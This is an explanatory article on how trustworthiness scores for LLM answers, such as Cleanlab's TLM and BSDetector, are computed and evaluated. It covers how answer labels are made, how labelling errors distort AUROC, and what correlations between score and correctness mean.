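# Correlation between trustworthiness scores and answer accuracy as a test of LLM reliability tools

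## What a trustworthiness score is and what has been claimed for it

A trustworthiness score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that a software tool gives to an answer from a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A higher score is meant to indicate that the answer is more likely to be right. LLMs sometimes make things up, and these "hallucinations" read just like the facts around them. A business that uses an LLM to process contracts or customers' questions therefore wants to accept the answers that score high and have a person check the rest.

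One such tool is the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM) from Cleanlab, a startup that three MIT computer-science PhDs founded in 2021. When TLM came out in April 2024, MIT Technology Review's *Chatbot answers are all made up* reported that Cleanlab had tested it on several LLMs and that its scores "correlate well with the accuracy of those models' responses". The article restated this more plainly as scores near 1 going with right answers and scores near 0 with wrong ones. The restatement is a different claim from the correlation, and a tool can satisfy either one while failing the other.

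### One answer and many answers

A score near 1 concerns one answer: this one is probably right. A correlation near 1 concerns a whole set of answers. To compute it, a tester collects some hundreds of answers and gives each a correctness label, the verdict right or wrong, which may come from an answer key, a person or a grading model. The tester writes 1 for right and 0 for wrong, sets the scores alongside, and works out a single number for the entire list. (Accuracy, strictly, is the share of right answers in a set. A single answer has a label but no accuracy, so "correlates with accuracy" is loose talk for "correlates with the labels".)

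If a tool gives every right answer 0.9 and every wrong answer 0.8, the correlation between score and correctness is exactly 1. Yet no wrong answer scores near 0, and a user who trusts everything above 0.7 will accept every wrong answer. If a model is right 95% of the time and a tool gives its answers random scores between 0.95 and 0.99, then 95% of the answers with a score near 1 are right, but the correlation is about 0.

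The article gives no figure for "well". Cleanlab's launch post, *Overcoming Hallucinations with the Trustworthy Language Model* (Athalye, Mueller and colleagues, 2024), uses measures other than correlation in its main comparison of scores, chiefly the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. So the reporter may well have used "correlate" to describe a finding about ranking.

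The article also describes a demonstration in which Curtis Northcutt, Cleanlab's chief executive, asked ChatGPT how many times the letter "n" appears in "enter". ChatGPT correctly answered one, but changed its answer to two after Northcutt repeated the question a few times. TLM answered "once" with a score of 0.63, which the article took as a sign that the answer "should not be trusted", even though it was correct. The score reflected the model's inconsistency on this question over many tries, which is useful to know but doesn't establish whether a particular answer is right. In the launch post, a correct sum about potatoes and hash browns scored 0.993, while a wrong answer about which number lies opposite 4 on a dartboard (the model gave 18; the right answer is 16) scored 0.379. Cleanlab chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often the scores distinguish right answers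 from wrong ones.

Cleanlab also claimed that its score reduces manual checking. Northcutt told MIT Technology Review that Berkeley Research Group, a consultancy, cut the work of finding references to health-care compliance problems in tens of thousands of documents by around 80%, because it checked only the documents with low scores. A large bank, which Northcutt would not name, reportedly more than halved its hand-checking in a similar search. The article gives no figure for errors in the documents that nobody read, so the savings in reading time do not establish that the results were good.

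### Where the number comes from

Most tools draw on one or more of four sources. Token probability needs the least extra computation, because the LLM already produces it when it answers. An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each position it computes how probable every possible next token is. A tool can use the average or the lowest probability among the answer's tokens as its score. However, some companies that sell LLMs do not give users these probabilities. The probabilities also measure how expected the wording was, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is true.

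A tool can instead ask the model to rate its own answer, most simply as a percentage. Another method, P(True), asks the model whether its answer is correct and uses the probability of a positive judgment as the score (*When Words Fall Short*, 2026). According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, report near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Stated confidence also changes with the wording of the request, which *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) says most benchmarks overlook because they use a single phrasing. Still, stated confidence is more than noise. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) altered and blocked signals inside models and found that a model forms its confidence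 while it produces the answer, stores it just after the answer's last token, and retrieves it when asked for it. The stored signal accounts for much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities don't explain.

A third source is agreement among repeated answers. The tool sends the model the same question several times, with some randomness switched on, and checks whether the answers match. This works on any model, but every repetition takes time and money.

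Trained detectors learn from labelled answers. The usual kind is a linear probe, a very small classifier that takes as input the model's hidden states (the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text). In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), the probe has the form p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state, w and b are weights fitted to the labelled answers, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A probe requires both labelled answers and access to the model's internals, so most customers of a closed commercial model cannot use one.

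No source of trustworthiness scores is best in every case. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compared several sources on three models. Probes generally did best on two, while stated confidence, after a statistical correction, did best on the third, gpt-oss-20b. Researchers have also developed many variants. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested 27 methods, of which 10 are based on tokens, 13 on consistency and four on self-rating. Sixteen of the 27 need access to the model's internal states.

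### BSDetector, step by step

Cleanlab published one method in full. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness* (Chen and Mueller, 2023) describes BSDetector (for "bad and speculative answers"), which combines the agreement between sampled answers with the model's rating of its own answer. It needs only the model's text output. Mueller is a co-founder of Cleanlab, and the company cites the paper as the research behind TLM.

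1. The model answers the question once with the randomness setting, called temperature, at 0. This is the answer that gets the score.
2. The model answers five more times at temperature 1, under a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The prompt is there to make the answers more varied. Ten samples instead of five brought only marginal gains on most of the test sets, at twice the price.
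3. A separate, much smaller language-inference model compares each sample with the original answer. Such a model reads two statements and estimates the probability that they contradict each other. BSDetector runs it in both orders, subtracts each probability from 1, and averages the two results to get a similarity s.
4. Because language-inference models are unreliable on one-word answers, BSDetector also checks for an exact match, r, which is 1 if the sample and the original are identical and 0 if not. The two go into a weighted sum, 0.8·s + 0.2·r, and the average of the five sums is the consistency, O.
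5. The model then gets its own original answer back with the question whether it is (A) correct, (B) incorrect or (C) "I am not sure". A follow-up asks whether it is really sure and makes it choose again. A counts 1, B counts 0 and C counts 0.5, and the average of the two is the self-check, S. Chen and Mueller chose this format because models that rated themselves from 0 to 100 nearly always landed above 90.
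6. The final score is C = 0.7·O + 0.3·S.

(The paper says that the 0.7 should grow the more one trusts the model's self-assessment. The formula works the other way round: a larger first weight gives the self-check less influence.)

Here is an invented case. The question is which river is the longest in France, and the model's original answer is "The Loire". The five samples, with made-up but plausible similarities, come out like this:

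| Sample | Similarity s | Exact match r | 0.8·s + 0.2·r |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Loire | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The Loire | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The Loire | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The Loire river | 0.95 | 0 | 0.76 |
| The Seine | 0.30 | 0 | 0.24 |

The last column adds up to 4.00, so O = 4.00 / 5 = 0.80. When asked twice whether "The Loire" is correct, the model picks "correct" the first time and "I am not sure" the second, so S = (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. The score is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.785.

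The procedure takes eight LLM calls, compared with one for a plain answer, and doesn't use an answer key. The 0.785 combines how consistent the model's answers were with how the model rated its own answer. Only a test on labeled data can show whether answers with that score are right 78.5% of the time.

### When the model repeats its mistake

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney" both originally and in all five samples. Every similarity and every exact match is 1, so O = 1. If the model also marks its answer correct both times in the self-check, the wrong answer gets a score of 1.00.

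Chen and Mueller note that a model may produce the same nonsensical answer every time, and they give this as a reason for adding the self-check. But the self-check has a weight of 0.3, so it can lower the score by at most 0.3. If the model answers "I am not sure" both times, the score for "Sydney" drops to 0.85, which is still above the 0.785 that the correct answer about the Loire received. If it rejects "Sydney" both times, the score drops only to 0.70. Conversely, a correct answer that all five samples contradict cannot score much above 0.3, even if the self-check fully supports it. The same model also does the self-check, with the same gaps in what it learned, so the self-check is likely to miss the errors that repeated sampling misses.

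According to MIT Technology Review, TLM sent each question to five versions of DBRX, an open-source model from Databricks, repeated the question with synonyms swapped in, and had the models comment on one another's answers. This helps to the extent that the models make different mistakes, but versions of one model may well make the same ones. Athalye and colleagues claim that TLM also captures the uncertainty that arises when a question is unlike anything in the model's training data, and that token probabilities and simple self-rating miss this uncertainty. An error the model makes with high confidence is harder to detect, though, because the falsehood may have appeared many times in its training data.

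TLM's scoring method has also changed. In 2024 the article listed token probabilities as a plan for future versions of TLM. The launch post, which Cleanlab later revised to cover newer models, describes repeated calls to a single base model that the customer picks, and lists "probabilistic measures" as part of the method. A correlation measured on one version of TLM with one base model is therefore evidence about that combination, and other combinations need their own tests.

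### TLM and comparable tools in 2026

Anyone can now read how TLM computes its scores. In December 2025 Cleanlab opened a public code repository, *Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)* (2025), under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows free use and modification. On 28 January 2026, Northcutt's *Letter from the CEO* (2026) announced that Handshake, a career network that also supplies data to AI labs, had acquired the company, and that its "singular focus" would be research into high-quality data for training frontier models. The deal covers Cleanlab's work on evaluating LLMs, but the letter sets out no plan for TLM. Cleanlab's undated guide to the paid online version, *Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)*, still invites users to sign up, which is weak evidence that the service is running.

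The health-care company CVS Health uses BSDetector's method in UQLM, a free Python package that likewise gives each answer a score from 0 to 1 and had a new release in November 2026. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) explain in *UQLM* that the package defaults to Chen and Mueller's mix of exact match, non-contradiction and self-judgment. A user with an answer key can have the package fit the weights in this mix to it, in which case the score does depend on labels. The package's page, UQLM's *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, also lists scores based on token probabilities, scores from panels of other LLMs acting as judges, and scores for the separate claims within a long text.

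Bouchard and colleagues name LM-Polygraph, SelfCheckGPT, LangKit and NeMo Guardrails as other toolkits with scores of this kind. NVIDIA, which makes NeMo Guardrails, has published a walkthrough for combining it with TLM. Ragas, Phoenix and DeepEval are easily confused with these toolkits, but they compare an answer with the text in the prompt. Bouchard and colleagues warn that an answer can do well on that comparison by echoing the prompt's phrasing and still be false.

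## What counts as an accurate answer

To test whether a trustworthiness score correlates with accuracy, a person or a program has to label each answer's accuracy. This is trivial for multiple-choice questions but harder for free text, where a right answer can take many forms. Every labelling mistake affects the correlation used to evaluate the tool. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. In 61 of them, a program labelled the answers, and only 14 of those 61 checked the program's labels against human labels.

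### How answers get their labels

The strictest rule is exact match, under which an answer is right only if it is identical to the reference answer in the key. Word overlap is more forgiving. A popular measure of it, ROUGE-L, comes from research on summaries and counts the words that appear in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. The usual version, called F1, doubles that count and divides it by the total number of words in the two texts. Any answer that reaches a threshold, commonly 0.3 or 0.5, counts as right. Here are five invented answers to "Who wrote *Emma*?", with "Jane Austen" in the key:

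| Answer | Exact match | ROUGE-L F1 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Austen | right | 1.00 | right | right |
| Austen | wrong | 0.67 | right | right |
| Emily Brontë or Jane Austen | wrong | 0.57 | right | right |
| Jane Smith | wrong | 0.50 | right | right |
| The novel Emma was written by the English author Jane Austen | wrong | 0.31 | right | wrong |

The full sentence is correct, but it scores lower than a wrong name and fails at the higher threshold. ROUGE-L recall, another version of the measure, divides the shared words by the length of the reference alone. It gives 1.00 to both the full sentence and the answer that hedges between two authors. Software can also add errors. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual code for BLEU, a related measure, returns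 zero whenever either text has fewer than four words. Most reference answers in the common question sets have one or two words.

An LLM judge avoids much of this. It receives the question, the reference and the answer, and replies yes or no depending on whether the answer means the same as the reference. The prompt in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) asks only for this comparison, not for the judge's own opinion on whether the answer is correct. Judges still make mistakes, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that their verdicts shift with the wording of the prompt, the position of the texts and the judge's own knowledge.

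Human raters are the usual standard for checking the other methods, but they too often only compare answers with a reference. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, told their raters to ignore what they knew, look nothing up and decide only whether the answer matched the reference. None of these methods, including human rating done this way, will therefore catch a mistake in the answer key. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, call label errors in popular benchmarks "pervasive". *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces some of them to older sets, such as the school-maths collection GSM8K, whose errors later benchmarks copied unchanged. In TriviaQA, a widely used set of quiz questions, the key to an item asking what kodkods, margays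 and caracals are reads "(Wild) at" instead of "(Wild) cat".

Chen and Mueller tested BSDetector on datasets including GSM8K and TriviaQA. TriviaQA's answer key omits some valid answers, so they also checked the models' responses to it by hand, which most papers in the survey did not do.

For computer code, a tester can run the program against unit tests, each of which compares its output with a known result, so nobody has to judge the wording of the answer. The label can still be wrong, because a program can pass every test and then fail on an input the tests don't cover.

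### What random label errors do

Suppose that mislabelled right answers get neither higher nor lower scores from the tool than other right answers, and that the same holds among wrong answers. A short calculation then gives the effect of the labelling mistakes on AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

Let A be the AUROC with perfect labels, a the share of "right" labels that are true, and b the share of "wrong" labels that are true. Draw one answer labelled right and one labelled wrong. Santilli and colleagues split what can happen into four cases:

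| The answer labelled "right" is really | The answer labelled "wrong" is really | Probability | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | ab | A |
| right | right | a(1 − b) | 0.5 |
| wrong | wrong | (1 − a)b | 0.5 |
| wrong | right | (1 − a)(1 − b) | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives A(a + b − 1) + 1 − (a + b)/2, which rearranges to

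AUROC_noisy = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(a + b − 1).

Random errors therefore move the result toward 0.5, the value for guessing. If half the answers in the sample are right and each label flips with probability p, then a and b both equal 1 − p, and the formula becomes A(1 − 2p) + p, the version that Ielanskyi and colleagues published. If the labeller flips 10% of labels in such a sample, a tool with a true AUROC of 0.80 gets 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.74, a tolerable loss of 0.06.

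Labelling errors lower the measured AUROC more when wrong answers are rare. Suppose a model gives 1,900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and a labeller flips only 5% of each. The labeller marks 95 right answers as wrong and 5 wrong answers as right. Of the 1,810 "right" labels, 1,805 are correct, so a is 0.997. Of the 190 "wrong" labels, only 95 are correct, so b is 0.5. The same tool, with a true AUROC of 0.8, now gets 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.497, or about 0.65. The equal-classes version would have predicted 0.77, so it should not be used here. Even a flawless tool, with a true AUROC of 1, would get only 0.75.

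This labeller correctly labels 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong answers, so a report could truthfully call it 95% accurate. The AUROC falls because some of the answers the labeller marks "wrong" are actually right, and their share of the "wrong" labels depends on how often the model errs. A tool can therefore look worse on a better model when only the mix of right and wrong answers has changed. The same labelling errors also lower the ordinary correlation, multiplying it by 0.8 in the first example and by about 0.67 in the second.

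Random labeling errors shrink every tool's distance from 0.5 by the same fraction, so the better tool still scores higher on average as long as a + b is above 1. A developer whose labels contain only random errors is more likely to understate the tool's performance than to overstate it.

### When the score and the label share a mistake

Labelling errors can raise a tool's measured AUROC if the same property of an answer influences both the score and the errors. Suppose there are 500 short answers and 500 long ones, with 400 right in each group, and a tool gives short answers a high score and long answers a low one. Its true AUROC is 0.50, which means its scores are no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. If the labelling rule marks 80 of the right long answers as wrong, the answers labelled right include 400 short and 320 long, those labelled wrong include 100 short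 and 180 long, and the measured AUROC rises to 0.60. If the rule marks half of the right long answers as wrong, it rises to 0.71.

Santilli and colleagues tested for this effect by running eight scoring methods on four models' answers to four question sets and labelling the answers in seven ways. Some scores depend on length by construction. The probability of a whole answer, for example, is a product of numbers below 1, so every extra token lowers it. ROUGE-L F1 also favours short answers, as the table about *Emma* shows. Answer length alone performed about as well as the real methods when the labels came from word overlap or from comparisons of text embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning), but it came last when LLM judges supplied the labels. The ranking of the other methods also changed. On 450 answers with four human ratings each, the LLM judges agreed with people more than the other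 labelling methods did.

The choice of labelling rule can change a score's AUROC considerably. On TriviaQA, however, *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) reported that this choice barely changed the AUROC, though it considerably changed the models' measured accuracy. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE labels with those of an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, for two small models and three question sets. For perplexity, a score based on average token probability, switching to the judge's labels lowered the AUROC on one model's answers to real Google queries from 0.852 to 0.584. (The paper gives this drop as 45.9%, which is relative to the lower figure; relative to the starting figure, it is 31%.) On the other model's answers to TriviaQA, perplexity's AUROC rose from 0.733 to 0.789. In another experiment, copying the sentences of each answer four times raised one AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964, although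 it added no facts.

Length can also be a real indicator of accuracy. In the same study, with the LLM judge's labels, the average length of several sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.721 on one model and 0.713 on the other. Semantic entropy, a respected method that measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, reached 0.773 and 0.732. Length came last in the work of Santilli and colleagues, and differences in set-up may explain the conflict. They asked for one brief but complete sentence every time, while *The Illusion of Progress* counted refusals as errors, and a refusal tends to be longer than a two-word answer.

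Researchers who can choose the labelling rule can make a method look better than it is, deliberately or not. For each of 14 methods, Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the rule that gave it the best results. One very simple method, which scores an answer by its least probable token, took 12.5% of the possible top-three places when the labels came from a range of LLM judges, and 50.0% with the most favourable rule. Perplexity rose from 12.5% to 44.4%.

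LLM judges reduce the problem but don't remove it. Ilia and Aziz had people label the answers of four small models and compared seven scores under human and automated labels. For one model's answers to TriviaQA, the model's stated confidence was the best score under human labels, with an AUROC of 0.92. Under the better automated labellers it averaged 0.81, which cut its distance from 0.5 by 26%. The same distance for semantic entropy fell by only 12%. Purely random errors would have reduced both by the same fraction, though with 100 answers some of the gap may be chance. For a different model, the worst of the seven scores had an AUROC of 0.67 under human labels, but the least accurate labellers raised it to 0.96 and usually ranked it first, whereas random errors would have lowered its AUROC.

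Santilli and colleagues warn that when one LLM supplies both the score and the labels, its errors in the two roles may be correlated. A model that keeps giving "Sydney" as the capital of Australia would also mark that answer right if the prompt asked for its opinion. Providing the reference answer "Canberra" mostly prevents this, which is a good reason to have judges only compare answers with a reference.

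Some benchmarks build a clue to correctness into their questions by pairing each right answer with a ready-made wrong one and placing both in the prompt. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports this in four of six test sets. On one of them, HaluEval, a simple comparison of the wording got an AUROC of 0.98 without using any information from the model. On RAGTruth, where models wrote their answers freely and experts labelled them afterwards, all 22 detection methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

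### Better labels, and what they cost

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose using several judges, with different models and prompts, and averaging the AUROCs. With one judge, the standard deviation of the result reached 0.04, or roughly plus or minus 0.08 at 95% confidence, which is as large as many of the differences between methods. Using four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. Their judging cost only about $40 in total.

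The halving is an expected result of the sampling method. Judges were drawn at random from a fixed pool of 14 runs, and the average of four independent draws always has half the spread of one. The figure therefore doesn't measure errors that all the judges share. Averaging AUROCs also doesn't remove the pull toward 0.5, because that pull affects every AUROC being averaged. A majority vote on each label can reduce it. If three judges each err independently on 10% of answers, their majority is wrong on only 2.8%. However, real judges learned from much the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

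Tasks with exact checks need no judge. Ielanskyi and colleagues used BigCodeBench, a set of Python problems with unit tests, and COLLIE, in which a model must write text that meets constraints a program can verify. Many different texts can satisfy the same COLLIE constraints, but most judges compared each text with the single example in the answer key. Only the largest judge, with a modified prompt, came close to the exact results. However, the same scoring methods did well on some tasks and badly on others, so a good result on Python problems is weak evidence that a method will work on contracts or medical questions.

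A human-checked sample can show how a judge errs on a particular task. Ilia and Aziz found that a fairly small sample was enough to separate good judges from bad ones. They also found that judges with similar agreement with people could rank the scores differently. They therefore recommend computing the AUROC on the sample twice, once with the human labels and once with the judge's. They call it a gamble to borrow a judge because it worked in another paper.

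Checking a small sample also leaves the judge's error rate uncertain. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports a manual check of 100 outputs in which the researchers disagreed with the judge once. That is reassuring, but one error in 100 is compatible with a true error rate of about 5%, which was enough to lower 0.80 to 0.65 in the example above.

A tester who has estimates of a and b could use the formula in reverse to estimate the true AUROC. Suppose the measured value is 0.65 and a person checks 50 of the "wrong" labels and confirms 25. The 95% range for b is then about 0.37 to 0.63, which puts the true AUROC anywhere from 0.74 to 0.91. When a model is mostly right, human checkers should focus on the "wrong" labels. The correction only works for random errors, and the tester has to repeat it for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied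 corrections to a model's measured accuracy and showed that using one set of judge error rates for different models can make a worse model look better, with high apparent confidence.

### Answers that resist a label

Some answers are neither entirely right nor entirely wrong. The discussion so far assumes that every answer is one or the other, and that the only difficulty is finding out which.

An answer can be partly right. Asked who the president of Italy is and since when, a model might reply "Sergio Mattarella, since 2017", which has the right name but the wrong year (it should be 2015). Santilli and colleagues' raters could accept extra detail unless it contradicted the reference, so their verdict would depend on whether the reference included a date. Such answers are common. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025)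 graded eight models first on the answer alone and then on both the answer and its date. On questions from Wikipedia, the stricter rule lowered their results by 21.7% on average. A tool that samples several answers may detect that the year varies and give a low score. Answer-only grading would count that score against the tool, even though the tool found a real error.

A tester could label a partly correct answer 0.5. An ordinary correlation can use that label, but AUROC in its usual form needs two classes, and somebody still has to decide that an answer with a wrong year loses half a mark. Splitting the answer into separate claims and labeling each one is cleaner, provided that the tool also scores them separately.

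A correct answer can be marked wrong because the benchmark's answer key is outdated. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, gives China as the most populous country, but India has since overtaken it. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined questions whose answers change over time, drawn from five popular benchmarks. By July 2025, the key was outdated for between 24% (Natural Questions) and 64% (BoolQ) of those questions. These figures are approximate because the automatic search for current answers was right in about 90% of the cases that people checked. GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for giving a current answer on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark.

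These errors also tend to fall on answers with high scores, because a well-informed model tends to be confident when it answers India. Marking those answers wrong makes a good tool look poor. If an older model confidently answers China, the answer is marked correct and the tool is credited for giving it a high score. Updating the key fixes this for a while, but some questions can't be fixed that way, such as the one in TriviaQA about who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year".

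"Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" has two right answers, Royalists and Parliamentarians. If the answer key lists both, either answer will be labeled correctly, but the trustworthiness score can still be too low. A model that knows the subject well may give one answer first and the other in its next few samples, and a tool like BSDetector will lower the score because the answers differ. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured this effect with 539 questions, each rewritten so that one version had a single right answer and another had several. It rated each scoring method on how well its scores identified the answers to withhold, where 0 is random choice and 1 is perfect. All 16 methods did worse on the questions with several right answers, and the result for stated confidence fell the most, from 0.611 to 0.262.

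If the answer key lists only one of several valid answers, a correct answer can be marked wrong, and the tool gets credit for giving it a low score. But *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that grading against the best match among all plausible references favors ambiguous questions, because their answers have more references to match.

When a question is unclear, the label for an answer depends on what the tester wants the model to do. *Why Don't You Know?* includes questions with key details removed, and counts a request for clarification as right and any definite answer as wrong, even if it happens to be true. Another tester could reasonably accept an answer to any sensible reading of the question. In the work of Ilia and Aziz, two human raters agreed less on deliberately ambiguous questions (0.75) than on TriviaQA (0.88), on a scale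 where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

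## What a correlation of 1, of 0 and in between means

Once every answer has a label, the correlation takes one line of arithmetic. Statisticians call it the point-biserial correlation, which is just the ordinary Pearson correlation when one of the two variables can only be 0 or 1:

r = (M1 − M0)/s · √(p(1 − p))

M1 is the mean score of the right answers, M0 is the mean score of the wrong ones, and p is the model's accuracy on the set. The standard deviation s measures the spread of all the scores (the square root of their average squared distance from the overall mean). The correlation lies between −1 and 1.

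Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets five right. A tool scores the right answers 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the wrong ones 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Then M1 = 0.78, M0 = 0.44, s = 0.2385 and p = 0.5, so

r = (0.34 / 0.2385) × 0.5 ≈ 0.71.

(Many programs divide by n − 1 instead of n when they compute a standard deviation. That version of s is 0.2514 here, and in this formula it would give 0.68. With hundreds of answers the difference disappears.)

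The square of r is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from the difference between the mean score of the right answers and that of the wrong ones. For an r of 0.71, that share is about half. The rest is variation among the right answers and among the wrong ones. An r of 0.71 does not mean that the tool sorts 71% of answers correctly, or that an answer has a 71% chance of being right.

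The size of the scores has no effect on r. If the tool divided all ten scores by 10, r would still be 0.71, although no answer would score above 0.09.

### The extremes, taken literally

The correlation r is 1 only when all right answers share one score and all wrong answers share a lower one. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 give r = 1, just as 0.9 and 0.8 do, because the size of the gap doesn't matter. Perfect separation alone is not enough. If five right answers score 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 and five wrong ones score 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 sorts them without error, but r is only 0.90.

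The simplest case of r = 0 is a score unrelated to correctness. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a result close to this, in which the confidence that models assigned to their own answers had much the same distribution whether the answers were right or wrong.

A score can also be informative when r = 0. Suppose a tool uses only three scores, and every answer at 0.5 is right while every answer at 0.1 or 0.9 is wrong. If there are equal numbers of answers at 0.1 and 0.9, the right and wrong answers both have an average score of 0.5, so r is 0. Yet a plot would show that the right answers are exactly those scored 0.5. Because r measures only whether accuracy tends to rise or fall with the score, a tester should plot the share of right answers at each score before rejecting a tool.

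*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) tests whether trained models' confidence follows their accuracy on a question in a straight line or in a U. In a U, confidence is high both on questions the model nearly always gets right and on those it nearly always gets wrong. If the two kinds of question are equally common, an answer with a high score is right about half the time, so the score doesn't help the user decide whether to trust the answer.

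r does not exist if every answer is right, because there is no M0, or if every score is the same, because s is 0. This happens in practice. A model that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of making no mistake on a test of 20 questions. Software usually prints "NaN" (not a number) in such cases, and a tester who averages r over several models should not count it as 0.

A negative r means that wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six models three short handwritten texts about happiness and asked which writer was 17, which was 28 and which was 45. The models also stated their confidence. The correlation between confidence and correctness was +0.12 for Claude Fable 5, close to 0 for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, and negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.14), Grok 4.5 (−0.21) and the 2024 model GPT-4o (−0.27).

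The formula turns these figures back into points of confidence. GPT-4o got about 28% of the matches right and its confidence had a standard deviation of 7.6 points, so its confidence averaged about 4.6 points *lower* on right answers than on wrong ones. Anyone who sent its low-confidence answers to a person for checking would have sent answers that tended to be right more often than the high-confidence ones.

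In principle, a score that is reliably negatively correlated with accuracy is as useful as one with an equally strong positive correlation, because the user can reverse the score. However, I would not count on the correlation staying negative.

Lee used only three texts, chosen because their style gives a false impression of the writers' ages, so the result may be weak evidence about other tasks. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) compared the probability that models assigned to their answers with correctness on six benchmarks. For base models, which have had no training in following instructions, the correlation was strongly positive on a set of maths problems and often negative on IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions. After further training, the same families of models had small positive correlations on IFEval.

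### The highest r a tool can reach

For most tools, r would stay below 1 even if the tool made no mistakes, because the label has only two values while the scores vary among the right answers. Barbiero (2024), in *Maximal point‐polyserial correlation for non‐normal random distributions*, calculates the highest possible r for several shapes of distribution.

If all the scores together follow a bell curve and the model has 50% accuracy, the highest possible correlation is 0.80. A tool reaches it by scoring every right answer above every wrong one. The right answers then average 0.80 standard deviations above the overall mean and the wrong answers 0.80 below, so M1 − M0 is 1.60 standard deviations, and multiplying by √(0.5 × 0.5) gives r = 0.80.

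When a model is 95% accurate, the best arrangement puts its wrong answers in the lowest 5% of the curve. The wrong answers average 2.06 standard deviations below the middle, and the right answers average 0.11 above it. The gap grows to 2.17, but √(0.95 × 0.05) is only 0.218, so r cannot exceed 2.17 × 0.218, or about 0.47. A tool with r = 0.45 on such a model would be nearly flawless.

Real scores often bunch up near 1, so these ceilings are only a guide. A tester can find the exact ceiling for any set of scores by sorting them, assigning the highest to the right answers, and recomputing r. For the ten answers above, the five highest scores average 0.82 and the five lowest 0.40, which gives a ceiling of 0.88, compared with the tool's actual r of 0.71.

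### The same tool on a weak model and a strong one

Accuracy also changes r when a tool is far from its ceiling. Suppose the scores of right answers follow one bell curve and those of wrong answers another, equally wide, and the two means are d standard deviations apart. (This standard deviation is the spread within each group, not the overall s.) McGrath and Meyer, in *When Effect Sizes Disagree* (2006), give the conversion

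r = d / √(d² + 1/(p(1 − p))).

When the mean scores of correct and incorrect answers differ by 1.5 standard deviations (d = 1.5), r is 0.60 for a model with 50% accuracy and 0.31 for one with 95%. The tool separates correct from incorrect answers equally well in both cases, and r differs only because the share of correct answers does.

| Accuracy | r when the groups are 1.5 standard deviations apart | Highest r if all scores together follow a bell curve |
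|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| 95% | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.15 | 0.27 |

(The two columns rest on different assumptions. Two bell curves far enough apart don't add up to a single bell curve, and r can then rise above the figures in the last column.)

McGrath and Meyer point out that rare events are harder to predict, and that researchers sometimes want a measure, such as r, that takes this rarity into account. If a company has a person check every answer that scores below the midpoint between the two groups, the tool with d = 1.5 flags 77% of the wrong answers and 23% of the right ones. At 50% accuracy, 77% of the answers the person checks are wrong, but at 95% accuracy only 15% are. The lower r reflects a real loss of usefulness, caused by the scarcity of errors rather than by a worse score.

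In real models, d need not stay fixed. Across the models and benchmarks that Zenn and Geiping studied, the correlation between probability and correctness tended to *rise* with accuracy. They computed their coefficients from the averages of ten groups of answers. Averaging removes most of the scatter, so these coefficients are not comparable with an r computed on single answers.

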